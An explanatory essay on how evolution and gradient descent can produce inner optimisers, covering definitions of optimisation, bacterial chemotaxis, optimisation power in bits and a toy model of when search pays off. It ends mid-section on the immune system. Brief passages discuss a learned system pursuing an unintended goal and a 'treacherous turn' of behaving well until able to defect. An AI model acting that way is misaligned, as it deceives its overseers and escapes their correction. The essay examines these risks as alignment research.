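# Why evolution and gradient descent can produce optimisers

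## Natural selection and gradient descent as search processes

In natural selection, inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave different numbers of offspring. Gradient descent, which engineers use to train almost all modern neural networks, adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. Both are search processes in the sense that they move through a very large space of possible designs and tend to arrive at ones that score well on some criterion. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986; passage reproduced by Today in Science History) that natural selection has "no vision, no foresight, no sight at all". Gradient descent also lacks foresight, because it consists of arithmetic on the current state of a network.

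Natural selection has produced animals that plan, most obviously people, and there is some evidence of planning in other species. The review *Time in mind* describes an experiment in which eight scrub-jays became familiar with two rooms, one of which reliably had breakfast the next morning while the other did not. During this phase the birds had only powdered food, which they could not store. One evening they unexpectedly received whole food items. Although they had eaten their fill, they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. A second review, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, reports that the result did not replicate in Canada jays, so it may not hold across the crow family.

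Gradient descent has also produced networks that plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network's designers had not built in a planning procedure or a model of the game, but Bush and colleagues found internal representations of future moves. When they altered those representations, the network's behaviour changed accordingly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a Sokoban network and finds that it builds plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals.

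Natural selection and gradient descent have no foresight, yet both can produce systems that have it. The explanation starts with what each process does in a single step.

### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so. Darwin gave the example of wolves, among which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more young, and the young inherit the long legs.

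A small calculation shows how this works over time. Suppose that a gene comes in two variants (alleles), A and a, that every wolf carries two copies of the gene, and that A lengthens the legs. Let p be A's share of all the copies in the population and q = 1 − p the share of a. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the relative numbers of offspring of wolves with two, one and no copies of A. In the simplest model, which leaves out chance and new mutations, A's share in the next generation is

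p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

If A starts at 1% of copies, and one copy gives a wolf 5% more offspring and two copies give 10% more, then w₀ = 1, w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 1.10. The numerator is 0.0105, the denominator is 1.001, and p′ is about 1.05%. This gain of 0.05 percentage points is too small to notice by watching the wolves. Repeating the calculation shows that A reaches half of all copies after about 95 generations and 99% after about 193. It spreads fastest in the middle, where it gains 1.2 percentage points in one generation. If wolves with exactly one copy did best, A would not take over, and the population would settle at a mixture of A and a.

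Advantages of this size occur in real populations. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked gene variants in the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They estimated each variant's selection coefficient, which is roughly its proportional reproductive advantage per generation. One variant of the immune gene HLA-DQB1 has a coefficient of 4.4% and rose in frequency from about 0% to about 20% in the past 4,000 years. The variant behind blood type B has a coefficient of 2.7% and rose from about 0% to about 10% in roughly 6,000 years.

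### Neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the output to further units. Programmers choose the arrangement of the units and a training loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A procedure, rather than the programmers, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

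That procedure is usually some form of gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The procedure then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest version, in which each weight changes at a rate of −α times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, where α is the learning rate.

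A network with one weight can illustrate the rule. Its output is the weight w times the input, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6.

- The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.
- The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. It is negative, so raising w lowers the loss.
- With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76.
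- A second step, with the slope worked out afresh, gives a weight of 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07.

Further steps bring the weight towards 3, where the loss is zero. Each step is calculated from the slope at the current weight, without using the number 3. The slope is a reliable guide only near that weight. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8 and the loss would rise to about 31. In a real network, each step adjusts all the weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, and training repeats the step many thousands of times on different batches of examples.

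This requires a correct output to compare with, and for many tasks nobody can supply one. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. The network acts, a program or a person assigns a reward to the outcome, and the procedure changes the weights so that actions with better-than-usual rewards become more probable. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the predominant way to fine-tune language models, that is, to train them further after they have learned from a large body of text. In Countdown, one of the paper's test tasks, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a problem, and the two right ones receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong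 ones 0.25 below. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Any internal procedure that reaches the target receives the same reward, whether it is a memorised pattern or a systematic trial of combinations.

### What "undirected" means in each case

Natural selection acts on variants that arise without direction. Mutations have physical causes, such as radiation, reactive chemicals and badly repaired chromosomes, but Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Rate and Nature of Mutations* says they arise "unconnected to an organism's needs". A wolf population short of prey does not get more mutations for long legs. The direction comes entirely from some variants leaving more copies than others.

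Selection also takes no account of later conditions. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant of the gene TYK2 rose from about 0% to about 9% between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. People with two copies of it are highly prone to tuberculosis. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the variant was helpful at first and became harmful when the diseases in circulation changed. Selection still raised its frequency for thousands of years, because selection depends only on a variant's effects at the time.

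Gradient descent is not blind in the same way. Keijser (2022) describes the gradient as the direction of steepest improvement and notes that methods without gradients typically need more trials. In the one-weight example the slope showed at once that w should go up. But it is a direction from where the network currently stands, and it carries no information about a much better set of weights far away, particularly one that lies beyond a region of worse ones. Biologists have a similar picture for selection, the adaptive landscape, which de Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, credit to Sewall Wright: a surface of average fitness laid over the space of gene frequencies. On either surface, movement depends on the local slope. (How this limits the designs that each process can reach is a matter for later.)

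Whitelam and colleagues proved that a very simple form of artificial evolution is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise in the limit of small mutations. A program adds a small random number to every weight of a single network, computes the loss again, and keeps the change only if the loss has not risen. In the one-weight example, a mutation from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss from 16 to 14.44 and is kept, while a mutation from 1 to 0.9 raises it to 17.64 and is discarded. The weight therefore rises on average, as it does under gradient descent. With many weights, the sideways parts of the surviving mutations cancel out on average, leaving the part along the gradient. In this version, the steepness of the slope doesn't affect the average speed. In a looser version that sometimes accepts a worse network, the average change matches the ordinary gradient descent rule exactly.

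Blind trials are inefficient. If σ is the typical size of the random change to one weight, the formula for the strict version implies average progress of about 0.4σ per trial along the gradient, regardless of the number of weights. The whole mutation has a length of about σ times the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with a million weights, average progress per trial is about 1/2,500 of the mutation's length.

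Given this, it is somewhat surprising that random search works on large language models at all. At each step, Qiu and colleagues made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, scored them, and moved the weights towards the alterations that had scored well. On Countdown this raised the accuracy of one model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of their reinforcement learning runs reached 32.5%. The models had already been trained in the ordinary way, so the result does not show that random search could have trained them from scratch. Random search is also useful when a gradient is hard to get. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because the training signal depends on how two separate answers from the model relate to each other, and standard backpropagation treats the two questions as independent inputs.

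The mathematical correspondence probably carries over to biology only in part. It assumes a fixed loss, a fixed number of continuously adjustable weights and very small mutations. But genomes are made of discrete letters, sexual species shuffle their genes in every generation, and the fitness of a trait can depend on what the rest of the population is doing. De Vladar and Barton point out that when fitness depends on frequency in this way, or when the shuffling is strong relative to selection, the adaptive landscape can fail as a description. Despite these complications, both processes make local changes and retain them according to present results.

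### Outer and inner optimisers

The standard vocabulary for this puzzle comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented within it. Gradient descent is an optimiser under this definition because it searches through possible weights, but most of the networks it produces are not. For example, training shapes a photograph-labelling network to make few errors, but the network generally does not search for anything when it labels a photograph. A network that compared possible plans and picked the best by some standard would be a second optimiser, in addition to the gradient descent that trained it.

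Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and they call its product a mesa-optimizer if that product is itself an optimiser. Plainer names are **outer optimiser** and **inner optimiser**. The **outer objective** (their base objective) is the criterion by which the outer optimiser keeps or changes its products, such as training loss, expected reward in reinforcement learning or, roughly, reproductive fitness in evolution. The **inner objective** (their mesa-objective) is the criterion the inner optimiser uses to choose among its own options. A network is an inner optimiser when the computation it carries out is a search; the term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent inside it.

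The two objectives need to be distinguished because programmers specify only the outer one. The inner objective is whatever happened to produce good results during training. After training, the loss plays no further part in what the network does, and an inner optimiser acts only on its inner objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the scheme with evolution. On their account, plants carry out fixed responses shaped by selection, whereas human brains also pursue goals other than spreading their genes. They call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". That seems about right, because evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce planners, but not that gradient descent is likely to. The Sokoban networks are better evidence about gradient descent, because it did produce them. However, Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence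 for the sharp left turn* (a "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities), calls human evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Pope argues that animals go through billions of steps of learning in a lifetime and lose the results at death, while selection shifts the balance of traits only slightly from one generation to the next.

Several questions remain open on any of these views. Why would a process that scores only results favour a product that searches, when a large enough set of fixed responses might score just as well? How could a series of small changes assemble such a product, if each change has to be useful when it occurs? What would the product's goal be, and how much might it differ from the criterion that shaped it? Such a difference raises a safety concern, since a capable system could competently pursue an unintended goal. How much search, in generations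 or computation, does it take before a capable optimiser appears?

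## What counts as an optimiser and how its power is measured

Whether a trained network is an optimiser depends partly on the definition, and researchers have proposed definitions that give different answers. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to run an internal search guided by a represented objective. Their definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so the system's behaviour alone can't show whether it qualifies. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but they don't count it as an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

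Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) argues against defining optimisers by their effects. One such definition counts a system as optimising for a goal if the goal would be less fully achieved without the system, or with its parts randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets this definition, because more water would escape without it. The definition can also exclude real optimisers, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a chess program is winning a game, and an equally good program will take over if it crashes. Removing the first program would not change the result, even though that program chooses its moves by search.

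Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for what a system appears to pursue, meaning the objective that a perfect observer would infer from the system's actions. Everything has a behavioural objective, but a bottle cap's is just to behave like a bottle cap, so knowing it doesn't help us predict anything new.

The definition is harder to apply to things that sense their surroundings and respond. A bacterium is a good test case because biologists understand its steering mechanism in unusual detail.

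### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards nutrients such as the amino acid aspartate, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It does this by alternating between fairly straight runs and brief tumbles, not by turning towards the food. Each tumble leaves it pointing in a new and largely unpredictable direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013) gives averages of about 1 second for a run, 0.1 seconds for a tumble and 68° for the change of direction. More recent tracking of 2,551 cells, in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, found 0.64 seconds, 0.19 seconds and 57°.

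The cell climbs towards food by adjusting when it tumbles. Othmer and colleagues and Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, describe the mechanism in similar terms:

1. Each cell has six to eight rotating filaments called flagella. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles.
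2. An enzyme called CheA sits next to receptors in the cell membrane and attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate drifts to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely, which causes tumbles.
3. When the receptors bind an attractant such as aspartate, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, so the current run tends to last longer. Another enzyme, CheZ, constantly removes phosphate from CheY, which keeps the signal up to date.
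4. A slower process then cancels the effect. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and CheB removes them. Because CheA stimulates CheB, a fall in CheA's activity lets methyl groups build up until the activity is back to normal.

The methyl groups act as a short-term memory of the concentration over the past few seconds. Receptor binding reflects the current concentration, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. Othmer and colleagues report that after a small, sudden rise in attractant, the motors start to respond within about 0.2 seconds, respond most strongly at 0.4 seconds and are back to normal at about 4 seconds. A constant concentration, even a fairly high one, has no lasting effect.

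The resulting bias is modest. According to *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium*, earlier studies found that runs up a gradient last about 1.5 times as long as runs down it. Some of the 23 cells in the paper's own experiment showed no difference. If a cell swam only straight up or straight down the gradient, and started in each direction equally often, a ratio of 1.5 would mean it spent 60% of its swimming time going up, and its net progress would be a fifth of the distance it swam.

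The mechanism also works with very little information. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical cell in a centimetre-long gradient acquires about 0.01 bits per second about how the concentration is changing, enough to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question about every 100 seconds. In shallow gradients, a perfect reading of the molecules arriving at the cell would supply at least 100 times as much information. The paper attributes the loss to noise in the cell's own signalling. Even so, the cells climb the gradient at close to the highest speed that so little information allows.

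### Selection and control

This is arguably search, because the cell tries directions more or less at random and keeps to the good ones for longer. Similarly, the simple evolutionary algorithm of Whitelam and colleagues keeps random changes that don't raise the loss.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection processes from control processes. A selection process can try many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Trying a bad candidate only takes time. A control process follows a single course of events, in which each action has real consequences and affects what is possible next. The bacterium is a controller because it can only try a direction by swimming in it. The evolutionary algorithm is a selection process because a rejected set of weights does not affect the final network.

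Demski argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection only, and that this leaves out some capable systems. A thermostat is a simple controller: it senses the temperature and corrects it when it is off. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats, with no target written down anywhere but with an ability to achieve complicated things in complicated environments. A guided missile may even contain a simple model of where its target is going. If it steers by applying a formula to that model, however, it still compares no options and so isn't an optimiser in the strict sense. (Demski is unsure how real missiles work.)

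A chess program combines selection and control. To its opponent, it is a controller, because every move it plays is final. Before each move, it performs selection by examining many possible continuations. Demski calls search inside a controller the best way we know to build very powerful controllers, but thinks systems start to look like agents somewhat before that point.

The boundary between selection and control is not completely sharp. Demski considers a gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds. The odds stay the same whatever the gambler does, as in selection, but every try wins or loses real money, as in control. Demski classes this as control but ends the essay still "somewhat confused", suggesting that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system rather than two types of system.

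### Search in the world and search in a model

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Wentworth (2021) thinks the important difference is where the options are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They could compare the rocks on a balance, one at a time, always keeping the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, put the numbers in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. The balance method is search in the world ("territory"), and the spreadsheet method is search in a model ("map").

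The same algorithm can fall on either side of this distinction. A computer could run the bacterium's rule on a simulated cell in a simulated gradient, then report the best location found. Bad moves would no longer leave a real bacterium worse off.

A spreadsheet takes effort to make, but it can be made before anyone knows what the task is and then used for many tasks, such as finding the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Wentworth suggests that this is why systems that search in a model seem more powerful. But using a model also introduces errors. For example, the scale may drift, or someone may pick up the wrong rock at the end. Many feedback controllers, by contrast, keep working even when their designers' understanding of the system is somewhat wrong.

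The two kinds of search differ in practice because a chess program can lose a million simulated games before it makes a move, while a bacterium can only test a direction by moving in it. Some readers of the essay objected that a model is also a physical thing, so the difference is only one of degree or of where information is stored. One described a missile that follows GPS until it nears the target and then switches to its own sensors, which seems to use both kinds of search. These objections are correct, but they don't remove the practical difference.

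### The view from outside

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour, whatever is happening inside it. An optimising system is a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Gradient descent qualifies because if someone reset the weight to 10 halfway through training the one-weight network described earlier, the following steps would bring it back towards 3. Billiard balls and satellites don't qualify. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, and a push puts a satellite in a new orbit with nothing to bring it back.

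A bottle cap does not count as an optimiser because the system never moves towards a smaller set of states. Water that starts in the bottle stays there, but a drop placed outside has no tendency to return. A tree clearly counts, since it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can grow a new trunk after someone has cut it down. No part of the tree does the optimising while the rest undergoes it. Flint applies the same reasoning to Filan's puzzle of whether a person's liver is an optimiser for money, given that the person could not earn any without it. In Flint's view, the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and asking whether the liver is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a car's fuel pump is what moves the car.

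The main drawback of this definition is that it is very broad. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one, since a small barrier would stop it. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom lets the ball get past barriers too, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance.

The table applies the definitions to six examples. An asterisk marks a verdict that seems to follow from a definition but that these writers did not give.

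| | Optimiser for Hubinger and colleagues? | Selection or control (Demski) | Optimising system for Flint? | Where it searches (Wentworth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No | Nowhere* |
| Thermostat | No | Control | Yes, with the room and heater* | In the world |
| Plant | No | Control | Yes | In the world* |
| Bacterium | No* | Control* | Yes, on average, if the gradient is stable* | In the world* |
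| Guided missile | No, if it only applies formulas | Control | Yes, while the target is in range* | In the world, if heat-seeking |
| Chess program | Yes | Control, using selection | Yes, if it reliably wins* | In a model* |

The definitions all classify the bottle cap the same way, and more or less do so for the chess program. They differ on every system in between, because those systems steer towards outcomes without comparing options internally.

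The examples also show that search and explicit objectives can occur separately. A thermostat has an explicit objective, the temperature on its dial, but it does not search. Natural selection searches through a great many variants without any representation of fitness. Taken literally, Hubinger and colleagues' definition would therefore exclude natural selection, their main analogy for training. They describe evolution as an optimiser only to a first approximation, and its lack of an explicit objective is one reason that qualification matters.

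### What this means for claims about networks

Different definitions require different evidence. To test whether a network and its environment form an optimising system in Flint's sense, a researcher can disturb the environment, for example by moving a box in the middle of a Sokoban game, and see whether the network still reaches the goal. A network could pass this test without searching if it had learned a large enough set of reactions. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires evidence from inside the network that it represents several options, scores them and acts on the result. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of this type in their Sokoban experiments, where changing the network's internal plans changed its moves. But a network could represent one plan without having compared it with others.

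Even a detailed account of the mechanism might not settle the matter. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Wentworth said that *E. coli* seems to do what an agent does, while biologists' models of it are just equations for how quantities change over time. Large models of this type are about as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network, and Wentworth knows of no good way to get from the low-level equations to a description of goals.

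The definitions also matter for safety, because learning that a network does not search would be reassuring about some dangers but not others. Demski tentatively suggests that a system that plans explicitly is more likely to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. A system that steers without search could still push strongly towards a bad outcome, though it would not have planned a betrayal. Hubinger and colleagues say their concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search makes coherent objectives likely, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

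Optimisers also differ in what Flint calls retargetability, which is how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can send it to a different destination, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells. A network with a distinct internal objective would probably be more like the robot, which could make it easier to correct but also easier to misuse.

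There is no agreed definition that combines these properties. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, lists finding one as a core research problem. For now, calling a network an optimiser is informative only if the speaker says which definition they mean.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

An optimiser can also be weak or strong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes to measure strength by how small a target a process hits. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimisation were taking place. Let P be the baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one. Then

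optimisation power = log₂(1/P) bits

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, hitting the best one takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so P is 1/4 and the result measures 2 bits.

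The best of 1,000 random tries will typically be in about the top thousandth of all outcomes, which is about 10 bits of optimisation power. Each further bit doubles the tries needed, so 20 bits take about a million and 30 bits about a billion. A search that uses feedback can need far fewer tries. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes in a row, and after each guess someone says whether it is further left or right. If you always guess the middle remaining box, you will find the prize in about ten guesses.

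Finding the prize counts as 10 bits with or without the hints. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another pointed out that reaching the top of a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many, even if both results are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, which the measure is not meant to capture. That is a reasonable reply, but it means a large number of bits can come from either a clever method or many attempts.

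The measure of optimisation power is fairly clear for selection processes, because the candidates and the scoring rule are known and anyone can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. Demski points out that control is different, because a controller follows only one path. The alternatives are hypothetical, and someone has to decide which ones to include in the comparison.

The measured optimisation power of the same thermostat in the same room depends on the baseline. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room within half a degree of 20°C. If the baseline treats all temperatures from 0°C to 32°C as equally likely, P is 1/32 and the thermostat achieves 5 bits. If the baseline is a heater that switches on and off at random, leaving the room equally likely to be anywhere from 16°C to 24°C, P is 1/8 and it achieves 3 bits. If the baseline is an unheated house in winter, the room might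 never reach 20°C, in which case P would be zero and the optimisation power infinite.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The commenter thinks working out the right default probabilities is more or less the whole problem, because they contain the information about which tasks are hard. The post adds that a ranking does not record how much better one outcome is than another, so the second-best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is nearly perfect or nearly as bad as the worst. The post tries a version that accounts for the size of these differences, but its results depend on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

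A high figure also doesn't prove that something is an optimiser. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the result scores 10 bits, measured against a fair coin and a preference for heads. But if the coin always lands heads, that fact explains the result, and there is no reason to attribute a goal to the coin. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to talk of optimisation when an observer can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. A strong chess program fits this description, since an amateur can expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

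### Executing adaptations and pursuing fitness

A measurement of optimisation power in bits depends on whose ranking of outcomes is used. Natural selection has, in effect, ranked designs by reproductive success for billions of years, but Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* argues that organisms generally don't rank outcomes that way. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped past organisms to reproduce. An adaptation-executer acts on such traits whatever their present effect, whereas a fitness-maximiser would work out which action would lead to the most copies of its genes and take it.

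Yudkowsky's main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them left more descendants, so the taste spread. In rich countries today they are cheap and plentiful, and the same taste can damage a person's health and chances of reproducing. A fitness-maximiser would stop eating biscuits unless it was starving. Human taste has hardly changed, because the abundance is too recent for selection to have had much effect. Yudkowsky compares the taste to a screwdriver, which does not change shape when its owner needs to turn a different type of screw.

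The bacterium *E. coli* is a simpler example. Its steering mechanism responds to changes in certain chemicals, and nothing in it calculates the effect on growth. Moving towards the chemicals that attract it often does help it grow. Colin and colleagues report that the strongest attractants tend to be the nutrients that the bacteria prefer to consume. But building and running the swimming machinery takes a lot of resources, and in a well-stirred liquid, where there is no gradient to follow, making it can significantly slow a population's growth.

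An organism can execute adaptations and also be an optimiser in the strict sense. Someone who wants chocolate may compare shops, check opening hours and plan a route, which is search in a model by any of the definitions above. The person is searching for a way to get chocolate and need not consider reproductive success. The person is therefore an inner optimiser, and chocolate is part of the inner objective. Selection influenced that objective only through its effects on the person's ancestors.

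## Why varied situations favour a product that searches

Someone planning how to get chocolate is searching, but an organism with enough fixed responses could in principle have left just as many descendants. Hubinger and colleagues explain why search emerges mainly by the variety of situations a system has to handle. The more situations there are, the harder it is to prepare a response to each in advance.

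### The argument from variety

The argument has four steps:

1. Performing well takes a minimum amount of optimisation. Most possible policies (mappings from what a system observes to what it does) fail, so something has to narrow them down to the few that work.
2. This narrowing can happen at two different times. The outer optimiser can do it in advance, by tuning fixed responses, or the product can do it on the spot, by comparing options once it knows what situation it is in.
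3. Work in advance has to cover every situation that might arise, whereas work on the spot only has to deal with the current one.
4. As situations become more varied, each one therefore receives less advance tuning, and a product that searches gains an advantage.

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so a network that plays it gains nothing by searching. Chess has far too many possible positions for simple rules to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess and Go programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a search procedure that programmers had written. They think a network that learned to play chess well without being given such a procedure would plausibly have to develop something similar internally. They apply the same reasoning to plants, whose fixed responses have to be simple because selection can do only a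 limited amount of tuning, spread over many situations.

### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues also express the argument as a small model with four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimisation power, in bits, that the outer optimiser applies. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. (In the previous section, P stood for a probability.)
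- x is the optimisation power, in bits, that the product itself applies in each situation.
- f(x) is the optimisation power that the outer optimiser must spend to get a product capable of x bits of search.

Spending f(x) on search leaves P − f(x) for tuning. Because no two situations share a policy, the tuning has to be split N ways, and each situation gets (P − f(x))/N. The product's own search does not have to be split, since the product runs it afresh each time and directs all x bits at the situation it is in. The total for each situation is

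(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that the outer optimiser arrives at the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

One more bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the slope of f. If those bits were used for tuning instead, each situation would get f′(x)/N bits. Adding more search is therefore better than tuning as long as f′(x) is less than N.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose that P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = 10x², so that each extra unit of search power x takes more bits than the last. The best x is where the slope of f, 20x, equals N, so x = N/20 if P is large enough.

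| Situations (N) | Best x (bits) | Training spent on search (bits) | Total per situation (bits) | Total without search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10,000 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are 10 situations, but more than triples it when there are 1,000. For 1,000 situations, the N/20 rule gives 50 bits of search, which would take 25,000 bits of training. That is more than the budget, so the whole budget goes to search and produces 31.6 bits.

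This choice of f overstates the value of search when N is small, because the first fraction of a bit from search uses almost none of the budget. A real search procedure has to generate options, predict their results and score them, and it may be useless until all of these parts work. Suppose, then, that any search at all requires an extra 1,000 bits. The best amount is still N/20 where the budget allows. It adds N/20 bits to each situation and takes away N/40 + 1,000/N bits of tuning, so it helps only if N/40 is greater than 1,000/N, which means N has to be above 200. With 100 situations, the best product that searches gets 92.5 bits per situation, against 100 for one that doesn't. With 1,000 situations, the best product that searches gets 30 bits per situation, against 10 for one that doesn't.

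The best product does no searching just below 200 but applies about 10 bits just above it.

### How well the premises hold

Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The least realistic is probably that every situation needs its own policy. Suppose 1,000 situations fall into 50 types, and one policy works for every situation of a given type. N is then effectively 50, each situation gets 200 bits of tuning, and search is not worth its fixed overhead. How to count situations is often unclear. One environment might always have the same broad features with random details, while another has two very different categories of situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that either could be said to have the larger N.

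Shared structure can also help search. Chess positions differ enormously, but the same rules apply in all of them, so one search procedure works for every position. Search does better when situations have different answers but the same method finds them, while fixed heuristics seem likely to do well when many situations have the same answer.

This kind of transfer is built into the model, because f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm, though they accept that the optimisation power needed to produce it will depend to some extent on the environment. If every situation instead needed its own search procedure, the outer optimiser would have to use f(x) of its optimisation power on each one, and the total would be P/N − f(x) + x. The argument would then fail, because the net benefit of search, x − f(x), would be the same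 however varied the situations were. With f(x) = 10x², that benefit could never exceed 0.025 bits.

The threshold depends on the shape of f, which is unknown for real training processes. If search needed a fixed 4,000 bits instead of 1,000, it would do better only above 400 situations. At 10,000 bits or more, the outer optimiser would never have enough bits to produce it. Even if a search procedure were the best product available, there might be no path of small improvements that leads to it.

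Finally, the model leaves out the time that search takes whenever the product runs. If the product made random tries and kept the best, 31.6 bits would take about 3 billion tries in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power caps x. A cap of 10 bits, or about a thousand tries, would reduce the total for 1,000 situations from 30 bits to 18, still more than the 10 bits available without search. They also expect that a penalty on running time would push the outer optimiser towards working out heuristics in advance. They thought this was generally better for many models of 2019, since developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it.

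Given these problems, the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore make inner optimisers less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks instead of one general system, although they say only that this "might" stay competitive with other approaches.

### The immune system as an evolved optimiser

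Natural selection has produced at least one search process that doesn't involve brains, the immune system's search for antibodies. Antibodies are proteins that bind to antigens, which are foreign material such as parts of viruses and bacteria. Microbes evolve much faster than vertebrates, and an antibody that fits one antigen often won't fit another. This is fairly close to the model's assumption that each situation needs its own policy.

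Vertebrates meet the problem by running a process of mutation and selection inside the body. DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2025), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, and Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, describe the main stages:

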